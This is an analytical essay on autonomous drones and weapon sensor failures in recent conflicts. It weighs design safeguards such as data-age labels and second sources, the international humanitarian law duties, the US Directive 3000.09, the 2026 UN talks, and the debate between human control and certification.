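The drones in the 2024 test and the Zaporizhzhia attack had no link to an operator, so neither case shows jamming breaking a link in flight. But jamming gives both armies a strong reason to build drones that don't need one. Russia's V2U attack drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports a Ukrainian intelligence assessment that this was probably a response to the jamming of satellite navigation.

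Jamming can also make autonomous drones cheaper to use than piloted ones. A Molniya costs about $300, and the cheapest Jetson Orin computer costs $249. If the $300 excludes the computer and every autonomous drone gets through, the computer pays for itself once jamming stops more than about 45% of the piloted drones. Including the cost of the warhead would lower that figure, and allowing for autonomous drones that miss would raise it.

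Autonomy can also save the lives of operators, who have to work near the front when the link has a short range. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. It also argues that requiring a person to approve every interception during a mass drone attack could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting interceptors fire under rules set in advance. That argument is strong for interceptors, whose targets normally have nobody on board, but it doesn't apply to a drone that looks for trucks or people on the ground.

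However, when a drone has no link, no one can notice that its target has changed. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel quoted in the Slovenian article *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, points out that a human pilot can hesitate or decide differently at the last moment, even from far away. He doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. A pilot can also notice things that the software has no category for, such as a man raising his hands or a bus pulling in beside a fuel tank.

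Under heavy jamming, though, the pilot may have neither live video nor a working command channel, so the choice is often between a drone that aborts its attack and one that continues unsupervised. Time can also run short earlier, when targets are being identified. Ukraine's Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds around the clock, and The Cipher Brief asks when human checking of such a list becomes a fiction. This concern applies less to a pilot who is steering one drone into one truck and has little else to look at.

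Removing the controller is therefore least dangerous in the last two or three seconds of an attack on a military vehicle in open country, and most dangerous when a drone searches a place where civilians live, because the controller would have had minutes to notice something wrong.

### What field reports leave out

Neither army has published the counts of attacks and mistakes needed to calculate an error rate for autonomous drones. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), citing Ars Technica, reports that nobody outside the test knows how well the "Terminator" drones chose targets compared with pilots. A drone that sends no video and destroys itself leaves few records, and Small Wars Journal warns that this makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

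The public knows about Russian drones largely from wreckage and about Ukrainian ones largely from interviews. Ukrainian investigators can examine Russian drones that fall in Ukrainian-held territory, but Ukraine's own drones mostly come down in areas Russia controls. According to Digital Trends, Fedorov said that Ukraine's recent tests of a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea had killed no civilians. He may be right, but someone would have had to inspect each site afterwards to know.

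These reports also cannot show how often a lost link has prevented a wrongful attack. Suppose jamming stops 600 attacks, 5% of which would have hit the wrong people. It has then prevented 30 wrongful attacks, but the wreckage from those looks the same as the rest. Software that completed all 600 attacks without the link would carry out those 30 too, unless it could recognise the mistake. An army could estimate how many wrongful attacks jamming prevents by sending a second drone to look at each target the first one never reached, but the second drone would have to arrive within minutes and send back its video through the same jamming.

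## Design rules and legal duties when data are incomplete

A common remedy for faulty data is to get a second source before anyone fires, for example by sending another drone to look at the target. Engineers and accident investigators also recommend displays that show the age and source of each item and mark failed sensors. They recommend that crews hold fire when identification fails, report faults to their superiors, and practise with unannounced failures. Each of these measures takes time or attention, or gives up some protection against real attacks, and researchers have tested few of them on people who control weapons.

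### Age, source and failed sensors

An age label beside a symbol would expose a frozen reading, but the same number of seconds can be harmless for one target and serious for another. If a controller can tolerate a position error of 500 metres, then:

oldest usable position = 500 metres / speed of the target

That is two seconds for an airliner flying at 250 metres per second and 33 seconds for a truck driving at 15. A circle around the last measured position would save the controller the arithmetic. Its radius would be the target's speed multiplied by the age of the measurement, so it would grow until a new detection arrived. With 200 tracks on the screen, though, the circles would soon hide the tracks, so designers would probably have to draw one only for a track the controller had selected.

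The formula sets no limit for a building, even though a building that stays in place can be turned into a school. At Minab, officials reportedly ignored the software's warnings about old intelligence. A stricter program would withhold coordinates until somebody had recorded a fresh check. That would take a lot of analysts' time, and people in a hurry might record checks they hadn't made.

Labeling each identification with its source helps prevent a copied mistake from being taken as independent confirmation. If three ships show an aircraft as hostile and all three labels read "entered by hand on one cruiser", they should count as one identification. However, Link 16 track messages carry an identity without the evidence behind it, so adding these labels would require changing the network as well as the display.

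A display could shade any area that no working sensor covers, so that operators don't mistake an unwatched area for an empty one. Shading would have worked for the deliberate gap in Gettysburg's radar coverage. When a sensor fails, however, shading works only if the equipment detects its own failure, and the misaligned launcher near Tehran would probably have passed any test of its power supply and signal strength. Checking its radar against an outside source could have caught the error. Most airliners broadcast their position by radio, and a receiver on the launcher would have placed each one far from where the radar showed it. An enemy can fake those broadcasts, so they are more useful for detecting a misaligned radar than for deciding which aircraft to spare.

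Every extra check also produces false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a ship monitors 300 parts and each produces one false alarm every 1,000 hours. The crew then hears about 36 false alarms in ten 12-hour watches. If one fault that matters occurs in the same period, a crew member who ignores every alarm is right 36 times out of 37. Making the monitors less sensitive reduces false alarms but tends to miss intermittent faults like those in Gettysburg's IFF.

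The software could instead keep minor faults off the main screen until the controller selects a track to attack, then list only those that affect that track. The warning would be relevant, but it would arrive when there was least time to act on it. The Canadian experiments with rifle aids give some reason to think that people use a warning well if it appears with the identification. Those experiments had one aid and one warning, so they can't show what happens with 300 warnings.

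### Two sources that fail together

Suppose each of two sources wrongly indicates an enemy for one friendly aircraft in 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for one in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each source's errors come from a fault they share, such as a computer that delays messages from both:

chance that both are wrong = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

That is roughly one in 900, about eleven times as often as with independent errors. The shared fault causes more than nine in ten of these double errors, so buying a better version of either sensor would prevent few of them. Kevin Eyer describes such a shared fault on Gettysburg, and if he is right, a voice call to the carrier would have bypassed it.

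A rule that requires two sources to agree before the crew fires also lets more attackers through. If each source recognises 95% of real missiles, both recognise only about 90%, so the share the crew may not shoot at rises from 5% to almost 10%.

Checking a second source also takes time, which matters more in air defence than in an attack on a building. A radar 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 km away, because the Earth's curve hides it. At 250 metres per second, the missile arrives 110 seconds after it appears, and a 30-second radio call uses more than a quarter of that time. The Kunduz aircrew could have waited 30 seconds for the same call with almost no disadvantage. It therefore makes sense to require a second source for nearly every attack on a building, and to arrange the sources for air defence beforehand so that the crew only has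 to look at them.

### Holding fire when identification fails

If Iran described the procedure correctly, the crew that shot down Flight 752 already had a rule to hold fire until it received approval, but the rule existed only as an instruction. An electronic lock would have been much harder to ignore, but an enemy could then easily have disabled the launcher by jamming the radio that carried the approval.

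An attacker or an equipment fault can trigger any default that depends on missing data. A ship that holds fire whenever IFF fails gives an attacker a reason to make it fail, and if a ship fires whenever a track is silent, one broken transponder can kill a friendly crew. The better default depends on the firing threshold, which changes between a quiet night and a missile raid.

Armed forces can partly avoid this choice by giving friendly aircraft another way to identify themselves, such as an agreed route, height or turn. The RAF had such a procedure in 2003, but the Tornado's crew didn't know they needed it. If every returning aircraft followed such a route, whatever its cockpit lights showed, the crew wouldn't need to know. But an enemy who learns the route can send a missile down it.

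### Reporting faults and practising with them

Operators can pass on a known fault in one sentence at a change of watch, but Gettysburg's new operators weren't told about theirs. Reporting a fault to headquarters is slower and less welcome. A captain who reports that his ship can't reliably recognise friendly aircraft may lose the mission, and the people who receive the report may already have a long list of defects. The report does little good unless somebody repairs the fault or restricts what the crew may shoot at until it is repaired.

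Someone also has to watch for faults after a system enters service. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials who were building ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on six had identified risks in operational use. The Pentagon's 2021 guidelines encourage monitoring, but they come from a memo, not a binding instruction, and the office that helps teach them had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the three systems whose officials didn't know may still be monitored.

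The evidence for training with unannounced failures comes mostly from outside the armed forces. In a laboratory study published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. The training reduced overreliance but didn't remove the risk that someone would follow a false diagnosis. By contrast, the training Patriot crews received before the 2003 war rewarded speed and trust in the system.

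Rehearsing failures too often could also mislead crews. Suppose an instructor disables the IFF in one exercise out of five, while at sea it is dead one time in 50. A crew that learns the exercise rate will put the chance of dead equipment at 20% instead of 2%. In the earlier example with equal losses, holding fire became the better choice once that chance rose above about 9%, so this crew would let real attackers through. Instructors can reduce the problem by telling crews how often the equipment fails in service while keeping the timing of each drill secret.

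### What the law requires

Three duties under international humanitarian law, the law on how armed forces may fight, apply directly to sensor faults, although the law has no special rule for them. The duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but not ratified the treaty, but it accepts many of its rules as binding custom.

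- **Feasible precautions.** People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must take feasible steps to limit harm to civilians. Many governments define "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones.
- **Doubt.** If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. A similar presumption covers objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools.
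- **Suspension.** An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, has special protection, or can't be hit without excessive harm to civilians.

The treaty sets no percentage for the "doubt" that triggers the presumption of protection, but some doubt must be allowed, or nobody could ever lawfully fire. The Pentagon disputed the presumption for years. In 2023 it revised its law of war manual to instruct forces to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This rule is stricter than a threshold based only on expected losses, which could permit firing at something that is probably an airliner.

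These duties protect civilians on the ground and in airliners, but not a navy's own pilots, because the protocol defines an attack as violence against the adversary. A captain who fires on a friendly jet is held to account mainly under his orders and military discipline.

### The controller who didn't know, and the commander who did

Suppose a ship's feed of aircraft altitudes has frozen, so an airliner climbing away appears to be flying level. The controller thinks the feed is working, but the commander has known for a week that it sometimes freezes.

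| Duty | Controller who didn't know | Commander who did |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible precautions | Use the checks within reach, such as a radio call or a list of civil flights | Warn the crew, arrange another source of height, and tighten the orders until someone repairs the feed |
| Presumption in doubt | Doubt may never arise, because the display looks normal | The known fault is itself a reason for doubt |
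| Suspension | Stop as soon as a colleague or a corrected display reveals the mistake | Stop for the same reason, and make sure that the warning reaches whoever is firing |

Lawyers generally judge an attack by the information reasonably available at the time, not by what investigators found later. If the controller had a minute to spare and could have checked the age of the height reading with one keystroke, he probably didn't do everything feasible. If nothing on board could have revealed the fault, he may not have broken any rule, even though the passengers died. Attention should then turn to the people who accepted the display for service. The protocol requires states to review new weapons before using them, and a review that never examined what happens when a feed freezes would be a poor one.

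The presumption of civilian status is weakest when a sensor fails silently, because it protects people only if the attacker is in doubt, and a silent failure gives the attacker no reason to doubt. A controller who doesn't know that the height reading can freeze may apply the rule in good faith and still fire on civilians.

Even though the commander knows about the fault, firing may still be lawful if something that looks like a missile is 40 seconds away and no other source exists. But he had a week to arrange another source, so much more was feasible for him than for the controller, and keeping the fault to himself would be very hard to defend. Refusing to read fault reports wouldn't reliably protect him, because information he could have had by asking may count as reasonably available.

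The duty to suspend an attack is harder to apply when a controller learns partway through that a feed has failed. The sounder reading is that the duty to verify continues while someone can still stop the attack, so the controller should pause if the failed feed was the main evidence and waiting is safe. On a narrower reading, the duty to suspend hasn't arisen, because the failure doesn't make it apparent that the target is civilian. Kunduz was simpler because the gunship kept firing after an officer had matched the coordinates to a hospital. Nobody can suspend an attack by a missile that can't be recalled or a drone without a radio link, so people have to do all the checking before launch and set tighter limits on where the weapon can go.

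A breach of these duties isn't automatically a crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though recklessness is sometimes enough, so an honest mistake usually leads to discipline at most. US Central Command took that view of the Kunduz strike. Victims may find this unsatisfying, especially where the mistake was honest only because nobody in a long chain of people passed on a warning.

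### The American directive

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version dates from January 2023 and requires designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several of its other requirements bear on faulty data:

- Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
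- Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its users intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator.
- Designers must minimise both the chance and the consequences of failures.
- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before service.

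The directive's closest equivalent to a hold-fire default is the rule about ending an attack or asking an operator. This rule works when the weapon can detect that it has exceeded its limits. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank within the permitted area and time gets no such signal. The interface rule has a similar gap, because "status" doesn't clearly include the age of a height reading or the source of a label.

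Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt from the senior review, provided they select objects and not people as targets. The exemption makes sense because these systems must respond quickly, and the rules on testing and interfaces still apply. But defensive systems of this general kind have a published record of shooting down airliners and friendly jets. The category boundaries are also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and wants the definitions updated.

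In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive to account for AI's growing capabilities, according to the Associated Press article *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a replacement by late November, but one may exist, since it revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV, that doctrine acknowledges that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is a stronger promise than the directive contains.

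### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, the treaty's review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two more years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

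This was less than many had wanted. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate one. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a result that most members support. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where no state has a veto. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

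Anews reports that the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference but left its legal force open. The ICRC (2026) thought the draft elements captured much of the common ground but said that a binding instrument would need several more. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would matter a great deal for sensor faults, though someone would have to decide how much testing makes a weapon predictable. For now, the existing law of war applies, and no new treaty requires anyone to change a display or a sensor.

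### Whether a person or a test should provide the safeguard

Heller reports in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that at least seventy states, including the United States and Britain, have backed calls for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. They disagree about what it requires. Under the demanding version, a person must have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, and the time and means to act on that information.

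The legal duties are the best argument for this version. They require somebody to judge whether a building is military, whether the likely civilian deaths are excessive, and whether either answer has changed. A person who knows only that a weapon will attack vehicles somewhere within 20 square kilometres can't make those judgements about a particular vehicle, or stop an attack on a bus they don't know is there.

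But the information reaches the person through equipment that can fail. The Kunduz aircrew had a camera, coordinates, a radio and more than an hour, and they attacked a hospital. The word "adequate" is also hard to apply. The rank test that Vinod and colleagues devised for displays could give the word a minimum meaning, but it couldn't establish whether a controller understands that the people below are patients.

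In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, calls for "meaningful human certification" at two stages. She thinks the demand for control in real time is misguided. People would first certify the legitimacy of a target and the conditions for attacking it. Designers would then have to prove that the weapon identifies such targets, responds to unexpected events and respects the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end US weapons makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

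Her cases show that having a human present can guarantee little. In 1994 American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. A crew member on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters into the area, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same aircraft didn't know. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, and a pilot about to release a weapon is also flying, navigating and watching for missiles. An outsider can at least check a test result, whereas two governments can both claim "meaningful control" and mean different things.

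Cummings concedes that engineers don't know how to test such systems for errors in unforeseen conditions, which is the main difficulty. AI has improved a great deal since 2019, so some of her doubts about machine vision are dated, but this one remains. Testing also takes many trials. If people attack the wrong target 2% of the time, a weapon needs 149 trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that it does better. If people make one such error in 1,000 attacks, it needs 2,995. Testing ten kinds of sensor fault to the same standard would take ten times as many trials. Armies also haven't published the human error rates that the weapon would have to beat.

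Certifying the weapon also doesn't check whether the target was chosen correctly. Cummings describes the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where an accurate bomb hit coordinates that came from faulty maps and a flawed review. She says the Tomahawk missile already meets her standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, but a Tomahawk hit the school in Minab. Her proposal covers this by requiring people to certify the target too, but that stage relies on human judgement just as much as the control she criticises. Certification would be more useful if testers also froze a data feed or supplied an old file, then recorded whether the weapon, or the people approving the target, stopped.

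Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger, and that decades of psychological research show no such person exists. He also rejects the objection that machines shouldn't decide to kill, because he thinks they only carry out rules that people wrote, so a human decision lies behind every attack. He expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have, and he prefers certification to control.

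The investigations give Heller plenty of support. The Vincennes crew reported a descent that their own computer's data contradicted, and the people watching Ahmadi's car in Kabul mistook a day of ordinary errands for a bomb plot. However, human error doesn't show that a machine would do better. Heller's claim about compliance is a forecast, and several of the worst errors began in the data. A weapon acting alone on the Tehran launcher's false heading might have fired sooner than the operator did. Petrov rejected his false alarm partly because of a judgement about strategy, which no sensor supplied. The published investigations also leave out most of the disasters that people prevented. And if a weapon applies a rule written two years earlier to a situation the rule's author never imagined, the result is a human decision only in a limited sense.

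Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, doubts that people can exercise meaningful control through such systems, however good the data are. She argues that the software selects what the operator sees, turns people into objects to be sorted, and works too fast to leave much time for moral thought, so the operator gradually becomes another component of the system. More information doesn't solve this, because it also comes through the system. Her argument fits a controller whose track, label and recommended action all come from one radar, and who has nothing to compare them with.

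Applying Schwarz's objection to every weapon that people control through a screen would also mean condemning the Patriot and Aegis systems that defend ships and cities from missiles, and probably most drone strikes. Schwarz also underrates how often people resist their equipment. The students in Tel Aviv relied too little on an accurate machine, and Petrov contradicted his. She could answer that the students were judging rectangles, and that Petrov had minutes to think and knew things that weren't on his display. A controller with 12,000 identified targets a week, or with half a minute and one symbol, has neither Petrov's time nor his outside knowledge. Her objection is therefore strongest where designers have given operators no independent source of information and no time to use one, and designers could change both.
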